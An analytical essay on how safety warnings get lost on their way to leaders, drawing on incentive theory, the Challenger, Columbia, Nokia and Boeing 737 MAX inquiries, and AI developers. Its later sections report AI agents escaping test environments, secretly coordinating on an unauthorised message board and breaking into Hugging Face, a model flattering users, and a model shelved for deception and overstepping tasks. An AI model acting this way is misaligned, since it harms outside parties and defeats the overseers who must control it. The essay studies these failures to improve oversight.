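The employee in Prendergast's model also cares only about her present boss's opinion. A red-team member who could easily get a job at a rival company may care more about her reputation among other researchers, and a dramatic finding may improve it more than a cautious one. There seems to be no public account of how frontier developers evaluate and pay their safety staff, so outsiders can't say whether the pressure to agree with the boss or to impress other researchers is stronger.

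### What to pay for

The simplest remedy is to stop basing pay on the boss's opinion. Prendergast shows that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. A tester on a fixed salary earns no more by guessing the boss's view, but she also earns no more by running the job 500 times instead of 50, so the company has to rely on her conscience. Even then, she may have reason to echo the boss. Gibbons (2001) points out in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* that subjective assessments may decide promotions and future pay even where current pay includes no incentives.

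Paying employees for measured results instead has its own problems. Gibbons recalls that Sears paid its repair-shop mechanics according to the profits on repairs, and they misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs. A red team paid a bonus for every finding would probably report many small ones. Ranking employees against each other also looks unwise, since Cummins and Nyman (2013) find that such competition can turn them into yes men, and that individual pay contracts ease the problem.

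Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that a well-designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, can secure both effort and honesty, so a firm does not have to choose between them. The result is theoretical, and it would be good to know whether any company has tried such a contract for safety work.

Levitt and Snyder (1997) conclude in *Is no news bad news?* that someone who warns of a bad outcome should earn less than someone whose project succeeds, but more than someone whose project fails without warning. One version of their theory also sets the amount. Suppose a company wants to release an AI model only if the chance that it is safe is at least 90%, and the team lead gets a $10,000 bonus if the release proves safe and none if it does harm. The bonus for a timely warning that stops the release should then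 be 90% of that, or $9,000. Neither bonus depends on the chief executive's opinion, so the lead does better to act on his own estimate. If he puts the chance at 80%, he expects only $8,000 from keeping quiet and does better to warn. If he puts it at 95%, he expects $9,500 and does better to carry on.

The scheme depends on the harm showing up before the company pays the bonus. Levitt and Snyder also identify a drawback. When a boss acts on a warning, he can no longer see what would have happened otherwise, which makes it harder to tell a diligent employee with bad luck from a lazy one. They recommend that the boss commit to letting some projects run even though he expects them to lose money, so that people keep working hard. That is hard to accept when letting a project run could mean a dangerous release. Delaying a release for further tests preserves more evidence than cancelling it, because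 the tests can still show whether the warning was right, as OpenAI's later evaluations of Astra did.

### Who speaks first

If a leader announces a view before the reports come in, the tester is in the situation described in the bottom row of the table, and he learns nothing from her report. The obvious advice is for him to write down his estimate and keep it private until he has read the reports.

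Silence can waste employees' time, however. *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations* (de Bettignies and Zabojnik, 2013) studies a manager who can tell a worker what she knows before he starts his research. Telling him spares him from rediscovering it, but can also reduce his effort, because his own findings then matter less to the outcome. The manager sometimes does better to pretend she knows nothing, even though in this theory the worker benefits from an accurate estimate and not from agreement. A sensible compromise for a chief executive might be to share facts but withhold conclusions. He would tell the testers that customers will let the AI model edit its own checks, but not that he thinks the model is safe.

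A post on Overcoming Bias objects that real bosses of yes men make their opinions plain. One explanation it offers is that most bosses have bosses of their own, who judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them, and that chief executives have to impress investors and customers in the same way. If that is right, the head of an AI developer can't easily keep his view of the next release private, because investors will ask about it and his testers can read his answer.

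## What inquiries found at NASA, Nokia and Boeing

Accident investigators can read the memos and question everyone who handled a warning, which researchers who survey employees can't do. The inquiries into NASA's two space shuttle losses give the fullest record. The evidence on Nokia comes from interviews by two researchers, and the evidence on Boeing comes from a congressional committee, an expert panel and regulators. Nobody in these inquiries was looking for flattery, so its near absence from their findings is only weak evidence that it played no part.

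### The night before Challenger's launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket because the rubber O-rings failed to seal it. *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* (1986), by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, describes how engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against launching the evening before.

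Launch approval went up through four levels. Contractors such as Thiokol were at the bottom, followed by project managers at NASA's Marshall center, the shuttle program manager, Arnold Aldrich, and, at the top, Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters.

The forecast for Challenger's launch time was about 26°F, and the coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold, stiff rings would seal too slowly, and they explained this to managers at NASA's Marshall center in a call at 5:45 pm. Judson Lovingood understood them to be recommending a delay, but his boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought they were raising questions to look into.

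In a second call, at 8:45 pm, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might force NASA to wait until April.

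Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers reversed the recommendation. Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that the boosters were ready to fly. That evening the managers instead tried to prove that the boosters would fail, and they couldn't. When Marshall asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he had no figures to offer.

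All three kinds of loss occurred within a few hours. The Thiokol and Marshall managers listened to the engineers and discounted what they said. Reinartz decided not to take the matter to Aldrich, and when he and Mulloy phoned Aldrich at about 11:30 pm to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters, they did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy told the commission that the question was for his own level to decide and had been resolved there. At 5 am he and Reinartz gave Marshall's director, William Lucas, a softened account, saying that Thiokol had raised a concern and then settled it. Lucas testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all the engineers opposed the flight. Aldrich, Moore and two other senior officials testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

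Some of the softening had begun earlier. In *An Accident Rooted in History*, another chapter of its report, the commission wrote that NASA had minimised the joint problems in briefings and reports as the problems grew worse. Aldrich also found that the booster project had stopped classing O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so its staff filed no anomaly reports on it and his office had one less way of noticing the erosion.

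The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves "in order to accommodate a major customer". If they still privately agreed with their engineers, this was opinion conformity toward a customer instead of a boss. Hardy and Mulloy had made their views plain before the private discussion, and in Prendergast's theory a subordinate's report is least informative when the boss's view is already known. But Lund testified that Hardy's reaction had made him wonder what he had missed, so he may have changed his mind. The senior vice president said that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him.

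### One in 100 or one in 100,000

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, reported that people at NASA put the chance of a flight ending in disaster anywhere from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers the lower ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

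Richard Feynman made his own risk estimate for the space shuttle's main engines. They had run for about 250,000 seconds in total, with some 16 serious failures, only three of them in the second half of that time. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so that is one surprise in 500 engine flights. Engineers at Marshall estimated the chance of engine failure at 1 in 300, while the managers they reported to put it at 1 in 100,000.

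NASA flew 135 shuttle missions in all and lost two of them. If the true risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of losing at least two would have been about 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million.

Managers may never have asked for the engineers' estimate, or they may have heard it and preferred their own. The gap between the estimates doesn't show which happened. Rank doesn't fully explain the gap, because engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, estimated 1 in 10,000, closer to management's figure than to that of Marshall's engineers.

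Feynman also traced how NASA's standards for certifying engines slipped. The original rule seems to have been that two sample engines had to run without failure for twice the time being certified. When cracks appeared in turbine blades, the limit became 1,375 seconds, the earliest point at which inspectors had found a crack. Later, NASA counted a blade as failed only if it broke right through, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

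### Vaughan's explanation

The sociologist Diane Vaughan set out to study Challenger as a case of misconduct, in which managers had knowingly broken rules to stay on schedule. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) recounts how the archives changed her mind. The commission was angry that Mulloy had repeatedly waived a launch restriction, and its members took "waive" to mean "ignore". At NASA, a waiver was a signed document that recorded an extra review. The phrase "acceptable risk", which alarmed Feynman, also appeared in the paperwork for other shuttle parts because the procedure required it.

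Vaughan found that managers and engineers had repeatedly discovered damage to the O-rings after flights, treated it as a possible danger, analysed it, redefined it as an acceptable risk and flown again. Each safe return became a precedent. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had written the assessments that justified earlier launches. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, which Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes as a process by which departures from norms become ingrained in an organisation.

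Vaughan gives three causes. People came to share a belief that the damage was tolerable. Budget cuts and the launch schedule made compromises between cost and safety seem a normal part of an engineer's job. The structure of the organisation hid how serious the problem was, even though everybody knew about the damage. In the pre-launch reviews, for example, day-long arguments at the lowest level shrank to two pages and ten minutes at the top.

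If she is right, people heard and investigated most of the warnings before January 1986 and reached the wrong conclusion together, rather than withholding or discounting them in the ordinary sense. An honest leader who did not care for praise would then have received the same two pages.

The rival explanation is that people gave way to pressure or fear. Vaughan's best evidence against it is that launches could be stopped, since the booster engineers had earlier started a two-month launch delay and NASA had already delayed Challenger itself three times. But her material includes an engineer who wished he had done everything in his power to stop the flight and explained that he was "not of that grade structure". She takes this as a sign of engineers' respect for hierarchy, though a psychologist might equally call it employee silence. Vaughan's interviewees mostly accepted her account when she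 sent them the draft, but Boisjoly was angry and told her, "You make us sound like puppets."

A third explanation is groupthink, the idea that a group's wish for harmony was to blame. According to Astronomy, this was the dominant explanation until Vaughan's book came out in 1996. It doesn't fit a two-hour argument very well, although nobody spoke when Reinartz asked at the end of the call whether anybody disagreed.

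Normalisation explains the years before the launch better than it explains the last night. It accounts for Marshall's astonishment at a limit of 53°F after 24 successful flights. But customer pressure seems a simpler explanation for why four managers dropped their own engineers' advice within half an hour of a customer's complaint, although Vaughan thinks the same three causes were at work there too.

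### The pictures nobody took of Columbia

In 1996 Vaughan predicted another accident. On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia during launch and hit the left wing at about 500 miles an hour. The shuttle broke up while returning to Earth on February 1, killing its crew of seven. In *Decision-making during the flight*, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) counted three staff requests for pictures of the wing in orbit and at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage.

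On the second day of the flight, before any analysis had begun, shuttle managers said that the foam strike was not a safety problem and that nobody needed to work on it over the holiday weekend. Boeing's engineers worked on it anyway. They used a formula calibrated on debris of about three cubic inches, though the foam was some 400 times larger. The formula predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. The engineers thought this was too pessimistic because the formula had overestimated damage in tests, but they wanted pictures to find out exactly where the foam had hit.

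On the seventh day of Columbia's final mission, one manager asked the military to start planning for pictures of the shuttle, and NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, had asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for the pictures, and they all said no. She did not ask the engineers analysing the foam strike. These engineers heard that they would have to show a "mandatory need", but they needed the pictures to do that.

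Rodney Rocha, who led the analysis for NASA, wrote an e-mail calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it. He later explained that he did not want to jump the chain of command. Detert and Edmondson found unspoken beliefs among employees at a large corporation, including that they should not go over the boss's head.

On January 24 the team presented its findings to so many engineers that people stood along the hallway, and it stressed how uncertain the results were. An hour later a manager summarised the findings aloud to Ham's group, without the charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty", but Ham's questions were about whether the damage would mean anything worse than replacing tiles after landing. The official minutes left out the foam strike.

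But the engineers also concluded that their analysis showed no danger to the flight, and two days after the briefing Rocha wrote to his managers that the last case had also shown no danger. Ham herself had called NASA's earlier reasons for continuing to fly after foam losses "lousy". The board noted that she was due to help manage the next mission, which a serious foam problem would have delayed.

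Ham also doubted that anyone could do anything about a damaged wing. According to CBS News, the board's chairman said NASA could have sent another shuttle, Atlantis, to rescue the crew if it had known of the damage early enough. Ham said she would have tried everything if she had known. Managers who think a problem has no remedy have less reason to look for it, whether or not they are vain.

In *The Accident's Organizational Causes*, the board wrote that NASA's briefings on its own safety culture did not reflect reality. NASA's leaders may therefore have been wrong both about the foam and about how likely they were to hear of it.

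### Fear at Nokia

Nokia was the world's largest maker of mobile phones when Apple introduced the iPhone in 2007, and within seven years it sold its phone business to Microsoft. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) draws on interviews with 76 people, including top and middle managers, engineers and outside experts, about the years from 2005 to 2010. Of the three cases, Nokia's shows most clearly how fear changes what leaders hear, though no lives were at risk.

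Vuori and Huy found that Nokia's top managers feared competitors and shareholders, and pressed middle managers for quick results without telling them how serious the outside threat was. Middle managers feared their superiors and each other, so they passed on less bad news and promised more than they could deliver. Top managers came to believe that Nokia's software was in better shape than it was, and they neglected the long-term work it needed.

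Interviewees described senior managers who lost their tempers and shouted. One recalled a colleague who would not challenge a decision because he had a family to support. Top managers also interpreted what they heard in a biased way, and many lacked the technical knowledge to question optimistic software reports. The chief executive of an AI company who can't judge a test for deception in a model is in a similar position.

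The middle managers withheld or softened information and told their bosses what they hoped to hear. On this account, they did so mainly to avoid punishment, whereas flatterers usually want to gain something. The reports may look the same in both cases, but a leader who has learned to ignore compliments could still frighten people into giving optimistic reports.

Vuori and Huy's evidence that Nokia's managers were afraid is better than their evidence that fear caused the company's collapse. The interviews took place afterward, when everyone knew the outcome, and a middle manager who blames a frightening boss also excuses himself. Nokia's software was old, and developers were already writing their apps for Apple and Google, so accurate reports might not have saved the company. Steve Jobs also had a reputation for shouting at people, and Apple succeeded.

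### Pressure at Boeing

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) write in *Unsafe at any AUC* that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around the software. Boeing had argued to regulators that the system's good record on a military tanker was enough evidence of its safety, although the MAX version had important differences that pilots did not learn about.

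In September 2020, the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published the results of an inquiry that traced the pressure to competition with Airbus, which led Boeing to hold down costs, keep to a tight schedule and avoid expensive simulator training for pilots. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), about that test. In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether the software was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor.

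The committee also published results from a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who check the company's designs on the regulator's behalf. Of those who answered, 39% perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing therefore had evidence two years before the first crash that its safety reporting might be unreliable. The survey didn't measure how many of these employees withheld a safety problem.

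Ed Pierson, a factory manager and one of the committee's best-known witnesses, urged Boeing in the summer of 2018 to pause production because tired workers were making mistakes. Boeing did not pause. His warning has become part of the story of the crashes, but it was about how the aircraft were assembled. Investigators identified the design of the software as the main cause, so a pause might not have prevented either crash.

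Congress then required a panel of experts to examine Boeing's safety culture. The panel reported in February 2024, after more than 250 interviews and a review of seven surveys. It found a disconnect between senior management and the rest of the company on safety culture. It also found employees who doubted that the reporting channels would protect them from retaliation. Boeing had by then reorganised the unit that works on the regulator's behalf, but the panel thought managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that decide layoffs.

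The pressure seems to have continued after the crashes. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Among other things, it alleged that an employee had pressed a colleague with delegated authority to approve a 737 MAX that the colleague had judged did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. The colleague evidently resisted and the incident came to light, but outsiders would be much less likely to hear of a colleague who gave in.

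### Hindsight and the launches that went well

People who investigate a disaster already know which warning mattered. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) describes hindsight bias as focusing on what someone did wrong instead of what was logical to do at the time. This bias can also affect whom investigators call as witnesses. Vaughan found that 15 working engineers took part in the call before Challenger's launch, and that the commission heard only from the seven who opposed launching. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favour of launching, but he was describing the room at Thiokol, and engineers at Marshall were also on the call.

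Studying only failures also cannot show whether accidents were more common after managers overruled an objection, because it leaves out the safe launches. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 launches, of which 10 end in accidents, and its managers overruled an objection before 9 of those 10. If they also overruled an objection before 198 of the 990 safe launches, then 9 of the 207 launches with an overruled objection failed, or about 4%, against 1 in 793 of the others. An overruled objection would be a very bad sign, even though about 96% of the launches that followed one were safe. If they had instead overruled objections before 891 of the safe launches, the accident rate would be 1% with or without an overruled objection.

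An inquiry that looked only at the accidents would find the same nine cases in both versions. Vaughan avoided part of this problem by reading almost a decade of booster decisions, including decisions for flights that returned safely. Nobody seems to have done the same for Nokia's successful phones or the aircraft Boeing delivered without trouble.

### How the cases compare

| Case | How the warnings failed | Main causes in the evidence | Any wish to please? |
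|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Managers discounted the engineers' advice, then gave one superior a softened version and others nothing | Years of accepting damage, the schedule, a customer's objections | Yes, towards a customer, according to the commission |
| Columbia | Managers discounted the strike early, doubts faded in a spoken summary, and an engineer kept back an e-mail | Earlier foam losses, the next flight's schedule, respect for the chain of command | None reported |
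| Nokia | Middle managers withheld and softened bad news, and top managers misread the rest | Fear of superiors and peers, and top managers' own fear of competitors | Optimistic reports, mainly from fear |
| Boeing 737 MAX | The company discounted engineers' questions and withheld a test result from its regulator | Cost, schedule, competition, fear of retaliation | None reported |

Warnings went missing in all four cases, and at NASA and Boeing they concerned hazards that later killed people. A leader's vanity is hard to find in any of them. Nokia comes closest, because its senior managers' tempers affected what people told them, but that is evidence of bad temper rather than a love of praise.

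The Challenger warning stopped two levels below Moore, and Mulloy said this was because the matter was his to settle. Nobody testified to being afraid of Moore or wanting to impress him. If vanity at the top were the main cause, we would expect warnings to reach the leader and be disregarded, or to stop because people dreaded the leader's reaction.

The people who changed their advice that night worked for Thiokol, a contractor, and wanted to keep NASA's business. AI developers also pay outsiders to test their models, and a small testing firm that depends on a developer for its next contract is in much the same position.

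## Test findings and incidents inside AI developers

No accident board has examined an AI developer the way the Columbia board examined NASA. Outsiders rely on the companies' own accounts of their failures, employees who talked to journalists, and testimony in a lawsuit. Companies choose which failures to write up, and employees who go to journalists usually have a complaint. Most of the public material concerns OpenAI.

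### An update that felt slightly off

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. The updated model also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, describes what its staff had known before the launch.

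OpenAI's automated evaluations of the model's behaviour had generally looked good. The company had also run an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and their reactions are compared with everyone else's, and these users seemed to like it. But some of the experienced staff who talk to each new model before its release said that this one "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly called it sycophantic, and some were more worried about changes in its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in its release process.

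OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold the update back because of these impressions alone. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call". By its own account, the people deciding knew of the testers' doubts but gave them too little weight. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the measurements over the testers.

Executives have some reason to discount testers' vague doubts. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel that something is off about 80% of the faulty updates and 40% of the good ones. When testers report that feeling, the chance that the update is faulty is only about 18%. A company that held back every time would delay four or five good updates for each bad one. That might still be worthwhile if a delay lasts a week and a bad update harms people, but a leader who decided against it would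 not necessarily be vain or careless.

The A/B test is harder to defend as a reason to launch. OpenAI traced part of the fault to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. People who like agreeable answers in training will also like them in an A/B test, so their approval could not reveal this fault. The model's flattery of its users distorted the information that reached decision makers, because the company received the users' approval as an encouraging test result. OpenAI's account does not suggest that anybody flattered an executive.

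OpenAI's account uses "we" throughout and doesn't name who made the decision, so outsiders can't tell whether the chief executive, Sam Altman, heard about the testers' doubts or whether someone several levels below him decided.

OpenAI also explained that it had used its deception tests more to track progress than to block launches. Under that process, the hypothetical tester's finding that a model lies about breaking rules might not have stopped a release even if everyone had passed it on accurately. OpenAI has since promised to treat deception and similar behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, and to act on testers' impressions even when the measurements look good.

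OpenAI did not mention a deadline when it explained the April 2025 decision. Schedule pressure had been an issue at GPT-4o's original launch a year earlier. The Sun Journal carried a 2024 article in which three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressed to rush a new testing protocol to meet a May launch date. OpenAI had invited employees to a party for the product before the tests began. A spokeswoman said at the time that the launch had been stressful but that the company had not cut corners.

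An invitation to a launch party gives staff a fairly clear idea of the boss's view, and Prendergast's theory predicts that they conform more when they know it. However, the three people complained of haste and did not allege that anyone had changed a finding.

### Six weeks of signs before the Hugging Face breach

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew whose models were responsible.

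On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, which supplies the dates below.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to | OpenAI has not said whom the team told |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to a hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
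| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service | They opened a security incident, took the service offline and made repairs; the hacking tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | An alert pointed to unusual account activity | Staff stopped the tests, and on July 20 they linked the activity to the Hugging Face breach |

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI reported that the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know that the message board existed or understand what the agents' communication meant, though an internal team had seen signs of both in late May. Staff had 46 days between that observation and the start of the breach.

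The team may not have seen why the May observation mattered, or may have told somebody who did not pursue it, so it is not clear that the team withheld a warning. OpenAI has not said which happened, and it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response.

The June 27 alert reached people who could have asked for a halt, and they discounted it. Their reasoning isn't public, but the alert was ambiguous. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to try to hack things, so suspicious activity may look like the test working as planned.

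The July 5 response to the warning was too narrow. Staff treated the incident as a damaged server with a security hole and fixed it within about two days. That was good work on the server, but it would do much less if agents had learned to cooperate against the rules. OpenAI now concedes that some early signs "could have triggered an earlier response".

The three groups were much like the three invented testers who each saw a model misreport its actions in 2 runs out of 50. Each group knew only part of what had happened and could reasonably think it minor. A leader who had heard about the events of May, June and July together would have had a much better reason to stop the tests.

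Unclear ownership seems to be the best-documented cause. OpenAI explained that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. It promised to define which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who may decide to pause a test, which suggests that decision rights had been unclear.

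One of the new rules also puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. When an automated monitor raises a severe alert, OpenAI expects the staff it reaches to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On the night before the Challenger launch, by contrast, Thiokol's engineers had to show that the boosters would fail, and they couldn't. OpenAI's rule depends on somebody treating the first sign as severe, which nobody did in May or June.

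### Speed, and a history of patching

Four people told Reuters, according to The Decoder, that OpenAI often runs several evaluations at once, and that these move so fast and produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. The system that models run on during evaluations was not monitored by default.

An anonymous OpenAI employee told TIME that models had broken out of test environments before and that staff "always try to patch them". The employee meant that nobody can foresee everything a creative model will do, but the remark also fits the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan found at NASA. If staff had dealt with earlier escapes by repairing the gap and carrying on, doing the same on July 5 would have looked normal.

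Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes an essay by David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches. Robinson argued that the company thrives "by trial and error", releasing products, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. In his view, this guarantees periodic failures that grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. If Robinson is right, hazards can get through even when OpenAI's leaders are well informed, because they can know that some failures will happen and accept them as part of learning.

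### Two employees who wrote to the top

In the clearest case of a discounted warning, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the breach. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that they were worried about poor monitoring of the newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures.

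This warning reached the executives in writing, and nobody had withheld or softened it. In the messages the newspaper saw, they gave the schedule as their reason for not acting on it. They don't seem to have disputed the warning, whereas a flattered executive might have answered that the company's monitoring was excellent.

Later evidence supports the two employees. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The two had asked for better monitoring, but not necessarily this kind, so the estimate does not prove that following their advice would have prevented the breach. In hindsight, these emails also stand out from the other warnings executives received that spring that came to nothing, and nobody outside the company knows how many of those there were.

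A Chinese summary of the article, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), relays OpenAI's reply. Spokesman Drew Pusateri said that the company takes every safety report seriously and has dedicated channels for raising concerns. He added that it had slowed some of its research and knew it had to improve faster. His reply, as relayed there, did not address what the executives had written to the two employees.

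Employees also told the newspaper that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make many of the everyday security decisions, and that Altman is not closely involved. If that is true, the chief executive's taste for praise probably does not explain these decisions. His distance from security might still matter, since staff notice what the head of a company spends time on.

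Fear of speaking up is also a poor explanation. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that until that month "we could raise safety concerns and disagree openly". Two of them had worked on the investigation of the breach. They had reason to criticise the company, which makes their praise of its earlier culture more credible. But the praise also supported their argument that the dismissals had damaged something valuable. Safety researchers may also have felt freer to object than an engineer on call at the weekend did.

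### What the outside investigators were free to examine

OpenAI invited two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the breach. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credit the company for this but point out that there were three investigators and they had six days. They had well over a thousand long transcripts and more than a million entries from the agents' message board to read.

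OpenAI also set the period the investigators could examine. Jackson and Ford say it ran from June 26 to July 13, while *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives July 7 to 13. Both periods exclude the late May observation, when a warning seems to have gone missing. The investigators focused on what the agents did, so they could not have determined why the staff acted as they did.

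OpenAI's own report does not explain why the company's leaders were unaware of something a team below them had seen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the report contains essentially no reasoning by any OpenAI employee. The presidential commission on Challenger could put Reinartz and Mulloy under oath and ask why they had not told Aldrich about the O-rings, but outsiders have to guess at the reason in OpenAI's case.

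More details may come out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the Alabama attorney general's office has subpoenaed OpenAI about the incident, and that other states' attorneys general have asked the company to preserve internal documents. Internal emails from May and June would show whether the team that noticed the agents told anybody, and what answer it got.

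### When bad news stopped a release

Leaders at AI developers do sometimes act on bad news even when doing so seriously disrupts their companies' work. After the breach, OpenAI shut down the research model that had done most of the damage and, on July 25, stopped training and using all models derived from it. By August it had also slowed work on Astra because it could not rule out that Astra had dangerous hacking abilities.

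The case closest to the invented tester's finding came in September 2026, when Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), adds that the company had paused training of its most advanced models.

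Weeks before a planned release, a worrying result about deception reached OpenAI's leadership and led the company to stop the release. Somebody must have described the finding in words strong enough to remain clear through several summaries, and leadership must have taken it seriously. This is good evidence against any claim that executives at these companies can't hear bad news.

The September episode is weaker evidence of how OpenAI's leaders behave in ordinary times. By then, the breach had made the company the subject of a subpoena and a worldwide argument about AI safety. A second incident would have been a disaster for the company, so even an executive who cared only about admiration had reason to listen. The two employees had written their warning about monitoring before the breach, when ignoring it seemed to have no consequences. The two episodes suggest that leaders' attention depends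 a good deal on recent events, which also seems true of NASA.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company was delaying the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision, and the announcement can't show whether he was well informed or merely cautious. Outside pressure may also have contributed, since Jackson and Ford had criticised Anthropic in August for not responding when OpenAI announced a brief pause.

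Executives can also win praise from journalists and safety researchers by publicly delaying a release. A chief executive who enjoys that approval might announce a pause that does little, or might too readily believe staff who exaggerate a danger. Flattery would then make risks look larger than they are, whereas the usual concern is that it hides them. There is no evidence that this happened at Anthropic, but vanity is worth considering as an explanation for a well-publicised delay, as it is for a hasty launch.

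Leaders have probably acted on warnings more often than the public record suggests. If a tester's finding delays a minor update by a week, the company has no reason to announce it. Outsiders hear about a warning when leaders shelve an expected model, or when they ignore the warning and something goes wrong.

### The chief executive as the reporter

A chief executive receives reports from staff and reports to the board. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Many employees threatened to leave, and he was back in charge within five days. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

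Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in a May 2024 interview that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had on several occasions given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well these were working. If she is right, warnings that had passed from testers up to Altman would not have reached the board. OpenAI's new chairman, Bret Taylor, rejected her criticism and pointed to a review by the law firm WilmerHale.

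OpenAI published a short summary of that review in March 2024. The lawyers had concluded that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust between the old board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, and that his conduct did not require his removal. This is evidence against the idea that the dispute was about a hidden danger. It doesn't answer Toner's complaint, because directors can lose trust in an executive when they can't rely on what he tells them about safety. According to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker article, the investigation never produced a written report, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers reached their conclusions or whom they believed.

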